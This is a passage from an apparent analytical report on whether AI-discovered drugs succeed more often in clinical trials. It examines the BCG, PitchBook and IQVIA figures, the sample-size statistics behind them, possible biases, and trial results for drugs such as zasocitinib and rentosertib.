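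The analysts compared these rates with historical industry rates of about 40% to 65% in Phase I and 30% to 40% in Phase II, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a summary of the paper on the site HealthManagement. By that comparison, AI-discovered drugs did clearly better than usual in Phase I and about the same in Phase II.

BCG's analysts also sorted the molecules by what AI had contributed, to see whether this affected success. Ten results were too few to compare the categories, which also overlapped, with rentosertib, for example, belonging in two. Old drugs repurposed for a new use dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 but made up only about 15% of it by 2023. Because a drug needs several years to get through Phase II, the ten with results probably include a larger share of repurposed drugs than the 2023 pipeline did. The 40% success rate is therefore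 weak evidence about the molecules that AI companies design today.

About half of the molecules were for cancer, where drugs fail more often than in most other diseases. If cancer makes up a smaller share of the whole industry's pipeline, a fair benchmark for the AI group would be somewhat below the industry average, and the group's 40% success rate would look a little better.

Companies stopped several of the Phase II drugs for reasons other than the trial results, such as new business priorities or operational problems. These drugs appear to be among the six that BCG did not count as successes. If companies dropped three of the six for business reasons, excluding those three would make the success rate four out of seven, or 57%. That rate would not be fairly comparable with the 29% benchmark, which counts drugs dropped for business reasons as failures. There were only three Phase I failures,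 and business decisions also explained many of them.

The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. They include nine failures, three in Phase I and six in Phase II, but 67 of the 75 molecules were still in trials in 2023, so only eight had dropped out. At least one molecule may have failed in one disease while its developer continued to test it in another. The two totals may also have slightly different cutoff dates.

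*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, points out that the molecules are also not a random sample. Those with results by 2023 came from the companies that started earliest and the trials that finished soonest.

### What BCG's figures imply for approvals

BCG's analysts combined their two rates with historical Phase III rates, since no AI-discovered drug had finished that stage. They estimated that a drug's chance of getting from Phase I to market would rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. Santoro (2026), who describes the estimate in ProMarket, objects that the whole gain comes from Phase I, the cheapest stage. By Santoro's figures, a Phase I study costs about $4 million on average, a Phase II study about $13 million and a Phase III trial $20 million or more.

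At BIO's industry rates, if only the Phase I success rate improves, from 52% to 87.5%, companies need to start about eight programs for each approval instead of about 13. That saves five Phase I programs, or roughly $20 million if each has one trial of average cost, plus the cost of discovering those five drugs. But companies still need between six and seven Phase II programs for each approval, because the later success rates have not changed. A doubled chance of approval therefore saves much less than half the cost of a new drug.

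In the study, 75 molecules had reached clinical trials, and about two dozen of those had completed Phase I. Santoro mistakenly describes the study as covering about two dozen molecules that had reached trials.

### PitchBook's reuse of BCG's data

PitchBook published its figures on 2 December 2025. *2026 Healthcare Outlook* (Wright, DeGagne and colleagues, 2025) cites BCG's paper for the Phase I rate, and the 40% rate and the count of ten trials in the same passage match BCG's Phase II results. PitchBook's earlier analysis and BCG's study are therefore one piece of evidence.

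The ten completed trials that BioSpace reported were therefore BCG's ten Phase II results, not every trial that AI-focused biotechs had finished by late 2025. PitchBook's table of success rates is dated 31 October 2025, but its AI results end in December 2023.

PitchBook did change the benchmark. In their text, Wright and colleagues call the 40% "in line with historical averages", as BCG's analysts had, but their table lists 29% as the current Phase II rate and 40% as the future one, a 38% improvement. BioSpace reported only the improvement. The 29% comes from BIO's study of 2011 to 2020. The same four successes in ten trials look ordinary against BCG's benchmark of 30% to 40% but like a clear advance against BIO's.

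If PitchBook also published the November 2026 report, its 29% is almost certainly BIO's figure again.

PitchBook's table also shows how its analysts arrived at an 18% chance of approval.

| Stage | Current success rate | PitchBook's projected rate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% | 80% |
| Phase II | 29% | 40% |
| Phase III | 58% | 60% |
| FDA review | 91% | 92% |
| Overall | 7.9% | 17.7% |

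They used the bottom of BCG's Phase I range and added small gains in Phase III and at the FDA's review. BCG's study contains no evidence for those later gains, but removing them would only lower the overall chance to about 16.8%.

Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited but still conclude that the data justify valuing AI-native drug companies at twice the level of others. Thirty-four trial outcomes are little evidence for such a large premium, especially since only the 24 from Phase I show a clear advantage over BCG's own benchmarks.

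### IQVIA's comparison of similar companies

The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (March 2026) has the best-designed comparison so far. IQVIA compared the AI programs it had vetted with others at similar small companies, whereas BCG and PitchBook used industry-wide averages.

The AI programs had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the most recent three years, presumably 2023 to 2025. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, calls this a substantial advantage over similar programs without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well. Roland gives no Phase II rate for either group and no Phase I rate for the programs without AI. The size of the AI group is also unknown.

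Roland treats the equal Phase II rates as good news. If AI merely helped companies push weak drugs into trials faster, those drugs would fail in patients and lower the Phase II rate. Since the rate did not fall, a larger share of the drugs that enter human trials should reach Phase III. As a rough illustration, at BIO's rates, 52 of 100 drugs would pass Phase I and about 15 would pass both phases. If 75 passed Phase I and the Phase II rate stayed at 29%, about 22 would pass both.

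The argument is sound but incomplete, because AI may not have caused the Phase I advantage. Roland mentions matching the companies by segment and size, but not matching the drugs by disease or by how well biologists understood their targets. If the AI programs more often pursued well-understood targets, a tendency that Bender and colleagues see in AI programs generally, they would have had an advantage in Phase I whatever software their chemists used. That would tend to help them in Phase II as well, which makes the equal result there less encouraging.

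IQVIA's analysts list "increased success rates among AI-driven programs" among the report's key findings. The increase Roland describes is only in Phase I.

IQVIA's 75% is lower than BCG's 87.5%, but in a group of 24 drugs the gap amounts to only three. The two counts cover mostly different years, so IQVIA's result is largely new evidence, even if some drugs appear in both.

### Counts of trials completed

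A newer count covers more drugs but does not measure success. Haque and Sai-Palm identified 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by 1 December 2025 (*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology). Sixty of them (51.3%) had completed Phase I and eight (6.8%) had completed Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

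These percentages aren't success rates, because a completed trial may have failed and most of the other 109 drugs may not have had time to finish Phase II. The abstract is more useful for showing how little Phase II evidence there was at the end of 2025.

Haque and Sai-Palm found eight drugs that had completed Phase II, which is odd because BCG's analysts had found ten two years earlier. The two teams may have defined AI drugs differently. They may also have treated canceled trials differently, since BCG's ten seem to include drugs that companies dropped for business reasons, and a canceled trial does not normally count as completed. A Phase II success rate for either group would be based on only eight or ten drugs.

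Estimates of the whole pipeline vary even more. According to IntuitionLabs, the industry-tracking site Medspark reported that AI-designed programs in trials rose from roughly two dozen in late 2023 to more than 173 in early 2026. The first figure looks like a mistake, because BCG's analysts counted 67 molecules still in trials in 2023 and 24 that had completed Phase I. They also found that the pipeline was growing by more than 60% a year. At 60%, 67 molecules would become about 172 in two years, so the later total is plausible, but the growth was closer to threefold than the sevenfold implied by Medspark's figures.

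### Later reviews that repeat the finding

Several papers also state that AI drugs do no better than others in Phase II, but they add little new evidence. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the same rates as BCG. Insilico's scientists wrote in their 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper on rentosertib that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as other drugs. As an AI company, Insilico has no obvious reason to understate AI's record, but its scientists may have relied on BCG's study, the main count available at the time.

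*Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, describes the overall progress of AI drugs through clinical development as similar to that of conventional drugs. This conflicts with the Phase I results of both BCG and IQVIA. However, the review's example of DSP-1181, which its developer dropped after Phase I even though the drug seemed safe, shows that drugs can fail Phase I for reasons other than safety. A high Phase I rate may therefore partly reflect companies' willingness to continue development.

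### Why the 45% and IQVIA's result can differ

The table sets these counts beside the November 2026 report.

| Source | Group | Number of programs | Phase I rate | Phase II rate | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG study (2024) | AI-discovered molecules at AI-native companies, results to December 2023 | 24 in Phase I, 10 in Phase II | 87.5% | 40% | Historical industry rates: 40% to 65% in Phase I, 30% to 40% in Phase II |
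| PitchBook, by Wright and colleagues (2025) | BCG's molecules | Same as BCG | 80% to 90% | 40% | BIO's industry averages: 52% in Phase I, 29% in Phase II |
| IQVIA Institute (2026) | Programs with verified AI use at small companies, latest three years | Unknown | 75% | On a par with comparison group | Programs without AI at similar companies |
| Haque and Sai-Palm (2026) | AI-enabled drugs in human trials by December 2025 | 117, of which 60 had completed Phase I and 8 Phase II | Not measured | Not measured | None |
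| November 2026 report | Programs at AI-native biotechs | Unknown | Unknown | 45% | Industry benchmark of 29% |

IQVIA's finding of no Phase II advantage is compatible with the 45% figure, because the comparison groups differ. If small companies that do not use AI also advance 45% of their Phase II programs, IQVIA would find no difference between the two groups, while a comparison of the AI companies with the whole industry would show a 16-point lead. That lead would come from company size rather than AI. Small companies might have a higher rate because many test a drug in only one disease, or a lower one because they run out of money more easily.

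The AI groups differ too, since IQVIA selected by program and the November 2026 report selected by company. IQVIA's three-year window also leaves out older decisions that a count going back to 2015 would include.

With so few drugs, the success rate also depends on how unusual cases are counted. Generate:Biomedicines, an AI-native company, began Phase III trials of its asthma antibody GB-0895 in December 2025 based on Phase I data, apparently without a separate Phase II trial. Adding GB-0895 to BCG's ten drugs as a Phase II success would give five out of 11, or 45%. Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, in May 2025 as part of a wider cut to its pipeline. The drug's Phase II trial had looked promising at first. Adding only REC-994 to the ten, as a failure, would give four out of 11, or 36%.

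IQVIA's comparison is the better test of whether AI itself helps, because both groups are small companies, but outsiders cannot check it without the Phase II numbers. The rate for small companies that do not use AI would be especially useful, because it would show whether 45% is unusual for companies of that size.

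## What the gap between 45% and 29% can show

The 16-point gap could come from AI, from luck, or from other differences between the AI-native companies' programs and the industry's. Luck matters more when there are fewer programs, and only the publisher of the November 2026 report knows how many produced the 45%. BCG's ten Phase II results and some invented samples show roughly how much the number of programs matters.

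### How far luck can move a success rate

A fair coin comes up heads half the time in the long run, but ten flips give seven or more heads about one time in six. The success rate from a handful of drug programs can likewise be well above or below the true rate, meaning the rate the same companies would reach over thousands of similar programs. Statisticians call this difference sampling error.

Suppose AI makes no difference, and each program at an AI-native company has a 29% chance of advancing. If 11 programs finish Phase II, the average number of successes is 11 × 0.29, or about 3.2, but the actual number varies. The chance of exactly k successes in n programs is:

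C(n, k) × 0.29^k × 0.71^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n programs succeed. For 11 programs, the formula gives a 12.1% chance of five successes, 5.0% for six and 1.8% for seven or more, or about 19% in total. So nearly one in five such groups would advance 45% or more of their programs by luck alone.

The 19% is the chance of a result at least this good if AI has no effect. The chance that AI has no effect is a different number, because it also depends on how plausible an effect was before anyone saw the data.

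A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If analysts calculated a 95% interval for each of many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Wilson's formula for the interval works fairly well even in small samples:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of programs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For five successes in 11 programs, the interval is (0.629 ± 0.342) ÷ 1.349, or 21% to 72%. The true rate could be well below the industry benchmark of 29% or more than twice that benchmark.

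The table repeats both calculations for other samples. Only the first row uses real results.

| Programs that advanced | Observed rate | 95% interval | Chance of doing at least this well if the true rate is 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 (BCG's count) | 40% | 17% to 69% | 32% |
| 5 of 11 | 45% | 21% to 72% | 19% |
| 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% | 9% |
| 18 of 40 | 45% | 31% to 60% | 2% |
| 45 of 100 | 45% | 36% to 55% | 0.05% |

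A 45% success rate across 100 programs would be strong evidence that the gap from the 29% benchmark isn't due to luck, but the same rate across 11 programs would be weak evidence. The benchmark's sampling error is small enough to ignore, assuming the figure comes from BIO's study of 9,704 programs.

The choice of benchmark matters even in a large sample. If 45 of 100 programs succeeded, the interval would be 36% to 55%. That excludes 29% but includes 40%, which is roughly the industry rate when analysts count only each drug's lead disease. If 40% is the fairer benchmark, this result would not show that AI-native companies do better.

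These calculations also treat each program as independent. But one company may run several programs with the same software and scientists, so its drugs tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of programs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of programs per company and ρ is the correlation between results within a company. If 100 programs came from 20 companies with five each, and ρ were 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 56 independent programs.

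### How many programs would be enough

Researchers usually plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for, if it exists. They normally count an effect as detected when chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. For a group with a true rate of r₁ and a known benchmark of r₀, the approximate number of programs is:

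n = [1.96 × √(r₀(1 − r₀)) + 0.84 × √(r₁(1 − r₁))]² ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²

With r₀ at 29% and r₁ at 45%, the required sample is (0.889 + 0.418)² ÷ 0.0256, or about 67 programs. If the benchmark were 40% instead, detecting a true rate of 45% would take about 760 programs, many more than AI-native companies have in human trials.

Eleven programs are far too few to reliably distinguish a 45% success rate from 29%. At least seven would have to advance, a rate of 64%, for the result to be significantly higher than 29% by the usual test. If the true rate were 45%, seven or more would advance only about 17% of the time, so analysts would miss a real improvement of 16 points about 83% of the time.

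### Differences that a larger sample would not remove

A larger sample narrows the interval, but it doesn't make the two groups more alike. If AI-native companies choose easier projects, a count of 1,000 programs would measure the effect of those choices very precisely, and readers might still credit that effect to AI.

**Disease mix.** Companies that work on easier diseases advance a larger share of their drugs, whatever software they use. Wong and colleagues' Phase II success rates, which tend to be higher than BIO's, were 32.7% in cancer and 65.7% in cardiovascular disease. A company with ten programs in each could expect 3.3 successes in cancer and 6.6 in cardiovascular disease, or about 49% overall. If nine of the 20 advanced, its success rate would be 45%, slightly lower than expected.

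The disease mix in the November 2026 report is unknown, so this bias could raise or lower the rate. About half of BCG's molecules were for cancer, which probably lowered the AI group's rate. If analysts know each program's disease, they can correct for the mix by adding up the industry success rate for each program to get an expected number of successes, then comparing it with the actual number.

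A drug is more likely to work in Phase II if another drug has already helped patients by acting on the same target. This probably raises the AI group's success rate, because the largest share of IQVIA's AI programs used AI to design molecules for known targets. To correct for this, analysts would need to know what evidence existed for each target when the program entered Phase II, especially whether a similar drug had worked in patients. They could then compare AI programs with other programs separately for proven and new targets.

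Licensed-in compounds, which a company buys from another developer, could raise or lower its Phase II success rate. The buyer can study a drug's earlier results and choose one that looks promising, but sellers often part with drugs they have lost interest in. To measure the effect, analysts would need to know where each compound came from and whether AI contributed before or after the purchase, then calculate the rate with and without the purchased drugs.

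**Companies with only one drug.** A company with 50 programs can drop one that gives a mediocre result. A company with a single drug may have to close if it drops that drug, so its managers have a reason to interpret the result favorably. Suppose 20 drugs finish Phase II, and six clearly work, three give ambiguous results and 11 fail. Cautious companies would advance only the six, for a success rate of 30%. Advancing the ambiguous three as well would raise the rate to 45%.

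This bias raises the transition rate and tends to lower the Phase III success rate. A shortage of money has the opposite effect, since a small company may abandon a good drug that it can't afford to test further. Analysts could separate the drugs' results from the companies' decisions by recording whether each trial met its endpoint, how much cash the company had, and what happened in Phase III.

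**Quietly dropped programs.** Private companies often announce successes but say nothing when they stop a program, which inflates the reported success rate. If analysts knew of nine successes and 11 failures, they would report 45%. If another 11 failures had gone unannounced, the true rate would be nine out of 31, or 29%. Missing failures could inflate the industry benchmark too, but the database staff behind BIO's figures follow programs for many years, so they have more time to find them. Analysts can correct for this bias by starting from trial registries, the public databases where developers list their trials, and tracing every Phase II program to an outcome.

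Even when a company publicly drops a drug, the decision can be hard to classify. Recursion's REC-994 seemed safe in Phase II but showed little evidence of working, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). IntuitionLabs, however, says the same trial gave a positive signal. Analysts could therefore disagree about whether the drug failed scientifically or Recursion dropped it for business reasons.

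The 29% benchmark probably describes 2011 to 2020, while many AI programs reached their Phase II decisions later. This bias seems small. Chancellor's rate for 2014 to 2023 is only about a point lower, so the 29% benchmark may slightly understate the AI group's lead. But if industry success rates have risen since 2023, it overstates the lead. Analysts could settle this with an industry rate for the same years as the AI programs, calculated under the same rules.

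Together, these biases could account for much of the gap even if easier targets, generous decisions and missing failures each added only a few percentage points.

### The case for a real signal

People who think AI is already improving trial results can accept that the Phase II sample is small, because that also limits what skeptics can conclude. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, describe a *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and finds that AI-derived drugs face the same bottleneck in Phase II as conventional ones. That fairly describes the record so far, but the record is too short to rule out an improvement. BCG's four successes in ten programs are compatible with a true success rate of 60%.

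Five successes in 11 programs is weak evidence, but it should still shift people's estimates a little. That result is about 1.9 times as likely if the true rate is 45% as it is if the rate is 29%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at about 66%. Forty-five successes in 100 programs would be about 300 times as likely under the higher rate. Both ratios favor the higher rate because 45% is almost exactly the rate that best fits the data, and neither is adjusted for the biases.

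The Phase I results give the optimists stronger evidence. BCG counted 21 successes in 24 programs, with a 95% interval for the success rate of 69% to 96%. If the true rate were 52%, as in BIO's industry figures, a group of 24 would do that well only about once in 3,500 tries. Even if it were 65%, the top of BCG's range of industry rates, the chance would be about 1.3%, so luck is a poor explanation. In BCG's study, Jayatunga and colleagues argue that the result shows AI is highly capable of finding or designing molecules with drug-like properties, such as being safe enough to give to people.

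The best argument combines this with IQVIA's finding that AI programs did as well as their peers in Phase II. Together, they suggest that the extra drugs passing Phase I were not weak. Company size does not explain the result, because IQVIA compared similar companies.

This supports a narrower claim than one might infer from the 45% rate. A drug company would benefit if AI brought more drugs to Phase III, even if each drug's chance of succeeding in Phase II stayed the same. But IQVIA found no Phase II advantage, which is evidence against a lead as large as 16 points over similar companies. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of IQVIA's AI group, which is unknown. Two small groups can have similar success rates by luck even when one is better.

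The Phase I advantage may also come from easier targets and repurposed drugs, and a test for luck can't detect either.

### A fair comparison

The cleanest test would be to assign AI to some drug programs at random, as clinical trials assign patients to a drug or a placebo. Companies are unlikely to agree to this, because they choose their methods for commercial and scientific reasons. A fair comparison therefore has to use the programs they have chosen to run and make the AI and non-AI groups as similar as possible.

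Analysts should define "AI program" in writing, including how they will treat purchased drugs and drugs that change owners. They should then use trial registries to list every program that entered Phase II between two dates, including those at companies that have since closed. People who don't know the results should decide which programs meet the definition. If the analysts publish the list before they collect the outcomes, others can notice if anyone later adds a success or removes a failure.

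Analysts drawing up a list of past programs can't hide every outcome from themselves, because some results will already be public. Listing only programs that are about to enter Phase II would avoid this, but the answer would take years.

Analysts need to compare each AI program with one or more similar programs that did not use AI. IQVIA's analysts compared companies of the same segment and size. A fuller comparison would also match programs by disease, type of molecule, year of entry into Phase II, evidence for the target, and whether the company bought the compound. It would also match companies by funds, because investors have valued AI-native biotechs at nearly twice the level of others, and a richer company can afford to continue with more drugs. Exact matches become harder to find as features are added. Analysts can then use statistical models to adjust for the remaining differences,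 but only for those they recorded.

Researchers should follow every program for the same length of time, perhaps four years, since a trial can last two years and Phase III may start more than a year after the results. They should then report how many programs advanced, stopped or remained undecided. They should also record the trial endpoints and any later Phase III results, which would show whether one group had advanced drugs on weaker evidence.

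This design needs more AI programs than a comparison with a fixed benchmark, because both groups now have sampling error. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2r(1 − r)) + 0.84 × √(r₁(1 − r₁) + r₀(1 − r₀))]² ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r is the average of the two rates. For 45% and 29% it is 37%, and the formula gives about 142 programs in each group. With four comparison programs for every AI program, a similar calculation lowers the number of AI programs to about 86. With 142 in each group, an observed gap of 16 points would have a 95% interval of about 5 to 27 points, so a difference would probably exist but its size would remain uncertain.

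The AI pipeline is approaching the necessary size. In August 2026, 中财网 counted 56 AI programs in Phase II and 15 in Phase III, without explaining its method. Those 71 programs would be enough for the simpler test against 29% if every one had a Phase II outcome, but they fall short of 86. The count also excludes programs that companies had already stopped. Analysts would have to find and add those failures, because most of the 15 Phase III programs have already succeeded in Phase II.

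## Results of individual AI drugs in patients

Too few AI programs have finished Phase II for a fair comparison, so trials of individual drugs are currently the best evidence of whether these medicines help patients. The table shows how an analyst calculating a Phase II transition rate would score the main drugs.

| Drug | Disease | Phase II trial | Phase II score | Latest known status | Evidence of benefit |
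|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | 259 patients, 12 weeks | Success | Under review in the US and Europe | Strong |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | 71 patients, 12 weeks | Success | Phase III | Suggestive |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | None | Depends on the rule for skipped stages | Phase III | None yet |
| REC-4881 | Inherited bowel polyps | In progress | Undecided | Phase II | Promising but early |
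| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Finished | Failure | Dropped in May 2025 | Weak |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | 91 patients, 28 days | Failure | Failed in April 2023 | None |
| VRG50635 | ALS | None | Not in the count | Failed in Phase I | None |

### Zasocitinib in psoriasis

Zasocitinib has the strongest results of any drug commonly described as AI-discovered. Its Phase II trial included 259 people with moderate to severe plaque psoriasis, which causes thick, scaly patches of skin. According to *From Convenience to Clinical Efficacy*, a review of this class of drug, each patient took a placebo or one of four daily doses, assigned at random, for 12 weeks, and doctors followed them for another four weeks.

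The doctors scored patients on the Psoriasis Area and Severity Index (PASI), which combines the area of the patches with their redness, thickness and scaling. The main measure was the share of patients whose score improved by at least 75%, known as PASI 75. By week 12, 44% of patients on 5 mg, 68% on 15 mg and 67% on 30 mg had reached PASI 75, compared with 6% on placebo, according to *New and Emerging Oral/Topical Small-Molecule Treatments for Psoriasis*. The lowest dose, 2 mg, did not clearly beat placebo. At the highest dose, a third of patients had completely clear skin, according to *JAK-STAT pathway-associated skin diseases*. Each group had only about 52 patients, but the gap of about 60 percentage points between the two highest doses and placebo is far too large to be due to chance.

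Takeda then ran two Phase III trials in 21 countries, with 693 and 1,108 patients, comparing zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older psoriasis pill. The two main endpoints at week 16 were PASI 75 and a doctor's rating of the skin as clear or almost clear. The table gives the ranges across the two trials, as reported in *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites* (Atta, 2026).

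| Result at week 16 | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | About 70% | 30% to 32% | 11% to 13% |
| At least 90% improvement (PASI 90) | 52% to 61% | 16% to 17% | 4% to 5% |
| Completely clear skin (PASI 100) | 25% to 33% | Under 5% | Under 1% |

Good Phase II results often shrink in Phase III, because companies take forward some drugs that did well in Phase II by chance. Zasocitinib's results did not shrink. The share of patients who improved by at least 90% was 46% at the highest dose in Phase II and slightly higher in Phase III, although doctors measured it four weeks later in Phase III. Among patients who responded, more than 90% kept their improvement through week 60, according to Atta.

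A third Phase III trial is more informative about the molecule's quality. Takeda compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, the Bristol Myers Squibb drug that blocks the same enzyme, TYK2, at the same regulatory region. The trial enrolled 606 adults, and neither they nor their doctors knew which pill they were taking. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reported from a dermatology congress in September that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. The difference is 22.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 29.

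Both drugs act on the same target, so the difference must come from the molecules and their doses. Takeda says that in laboratory tests zasocitinib is more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for the related JAK enzymes. In principle, this lets doctors block TYK2 very thoroughly without affecting the JAK enzymes. Nimbus and Schrödinger used computer models to design for this selectivity, but they could also learn from Bristol Myers Squibb's earlier work, and chemists who follow a competitor often make a better drug with or without advanced software.

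Zasocitinib also caused more side effects than apremilast or placebo. Through week 16 of the two larger trials, 62.1% of patients taking it reported an adverse event, compared with 50.5% on apremilast and 46.9% on placebo. The most common were colds, other nose and throat infections, and acne. Serious events were rare but also more frequent on zasocitinib, at 3% compared with 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on placebo. Takeda says it found no notable new safety problem. Trials of this size can still miss rare harms, which matter for a drug that people may take for decades.

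Zasocitinib would count as one Phase II success in any tally that includes it, or as two if each disease is treated as a separate program. In a Phase II trial in psoriatic arthritis, about 54% of patients on the two higher doses had at least a 20% improvement in their joint symptoms, compared with 29% on placebo, according to *JAK-STAT pathway-associated skin diseases*. Takeda has since started Phase III in that disease and is also running Phase II trials in Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis, vitiligo and hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin condition. Zasocitinib could eventually account for six Phase II results, a large share of a sample as small as BCG's ten.

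### Rentosertib in lung fibrosis

Rentosertib is a more ambitious test of AI, since software found its target as well as its molecule, but there is much less evidence that it works. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico first tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers. The company then ran a Phase IIa trial in 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis at 22 hospitals in China. Patients took a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

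The drug met its primary endpoint, safety, according to Insilico Medicine (2025). Side effects were about equally common in every group, and most were mild or moderate. The rarer ones included liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Patients could keep taking their usual medicines during the trial.

Most of the excitement came from a secondary endpoint, forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. Approved drugs for this disease only slow the loss of lung function, so a true increase would be an advance.

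Each group had only about 18 patients, and lung measurements vary a lot. The *Nature Medicine* paper gives a 95% interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Combining the two gives a rough interval of −10 to 250 mL for the difference between the groups. The drug probably helped, but the interval barely includes zero, so it may have had no effect.

A measurement error in one patient can noticeably change these averages. In two patients, lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, so the researchers also ran the analysis without them. In a group of 18, an error of 600 mL in one patient's starting value moves the average by 33 mL, more than a quarter of the gap between rentosertib and placebo. Neither patient was in the 60 mg group, but one was on placebo.

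Two other findings give the result some support. Insilico reports that the benefit increased with the dose, as it should if the drug works. Blood tests of patients on the high dose also showed lower levels of several proteins linked to scarring and higher levels of one that calms inflammation, which fits the theory that blocking TNIK reduces scarring. But researchers who measure many proteins in a few patients will find some changes by chance, and Insilico describes this analysis as exploratory. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College, called the sample in each group "relatively limited" and said larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

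Xu is now leading the Phase III trial, which Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on July 7. Insilico plans to enroll 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks with either rentosertib or a placebo. The trial will have more than four times as many patients as the earlier trial and last more than four times as long, so it should show whether the early gain is real and lasts. All 47 hospitals are in China, and the trial registry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Insilico has also registered a 60-patient Phase IIa trial in the United States, but no results from it appear to be public.

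In a transition-rate count, rentosertib would count as a success from September 2026, when its first Phase III patient received a dose, or from July if the analyst went by Insilico's announcement. In both cases, it would count because Insilico decided to run a larger trial after a small one with encouraging results. That is much weaker evidence of benefit than zasocitinib's success, although the two count equally in the total.

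### GB-0895 in severe asthma

Generate:Biomedicines' asthma antibody, GB-0895, is also in Phase III, but there is no published evidence that it relieves asthma. The antibody blocks TSLP, a protein that sets off inflammation in the airways. Generate says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body. In Phase I, the company gave it to 96 patients and found that the body took about 89 days to clear half of it, according to IntuitionLabs. Patients might therefore need only two injections a year.

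Generate could skip a separate Phase II trial partly because the target was already proven. Tezepelumab, an antibody from Amgen and AstraZeneca that also blocks TSLP, has had FDA approval for severe asthma since 2021. Generate plans to enroll 786 people in each of two Phase III trials and expects the main results in late 2028 or early 2029. GB-0895 would count as a success under Wong and colleagues' rule for skipped stages but would be left out of a count of observed transitions.

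### Recursion's REC-4881 and REC-994

Recursion is testing REC-4881, the former Takeda cancer drug, in people with familial adenomatous polyposis, who almost always develop bowel cancer without surgery. The trial measures polyp burden, which reflects the number and size of a patient's polyps. According to IntuitionLabs, Recursion reported in its first-quarter 2026 update that polyp burden had fallen by a median of 43% after 13 weeks and 53% after 25 weeks.

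The result is promising because the inherited fault behind these polyps is permanent, so they would not normally shrink this much on their own. But a median of 43% means that half the patients improved by less than that, and some may not have improved at all. IntuitionLabs gives neither the number of patients nor any result for untreated patients, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. Smaller polyps are also only a stand-in for what matters most to patients, avoiding cancer and surgery. As of July 2026 the drug was still in Phase II, so a transition rate would not yet include it.

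Recursion's REC-994 got further and then failed. The drug was for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of malformed blood vessels in the brain can bleed. In the Phase II trial, the clusters shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo, according to IntuitionLabs.

If the groups were small, analysts could reasonably call this result either promising or unconvincing. With 18 patients in each group, for example, those percentages would mean nine improved on the drug and five on placebo. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large in its favor would occur about 15% of the time. Shrinkage on a scan also doesn't show that patients had fewer bleeds or symptoms.

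Recursion dropped REC-994 in May 2025, so the drug would count as a failure in a transition rate whatever its trial showed. On the same day, the company dropped two other drugs that had reached human trials, REC-2282 for a hereditary tumor disorder and REC-3964 for a gut infection. If all three were in Phase II, adding them to BCG's ten results would lower the success rate from 40% to 31%. One company's budget decision could therefore remove most of the AI group's lead over the 29% benchmark.

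### BEN-2293 and VRG50635

BenevolentAI, a British AI company, developed BEN-2293 as an ointment for atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema. The drug blocks the Trk receptors, through which nerve growth factors act on cells, and the company hoped it would relieve both itching and inflammation. BenevolentAI tested it in 91 adults for 28 days. The ointment was safe, but in April 2023 the company announced that it had relieved neither symptom better than placebo. BenevolentAI then cut about 180 jobs, according to IntuitionLabs.

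BEN-2293 shows why a count of trials that met their endpoints can mislead. Its endpoints for itch and inflammation were secondary, as lung function was for rentosertib. Both drugs met their safety endpoint, so an analyst who looked only at that endpoint would record two successes. The transition rate separates them correctly because BenevolentAI's drug did not advance. The trial lasted four weeks, which is short for a chronic skin disease, and a longer one might have found a small effect, but the results gave the company no reason to run one. BEN-2293 failed before BCG's cutoff of December 2023, so it was probably one of the six Phase II drugs that BCG did not count as successes.

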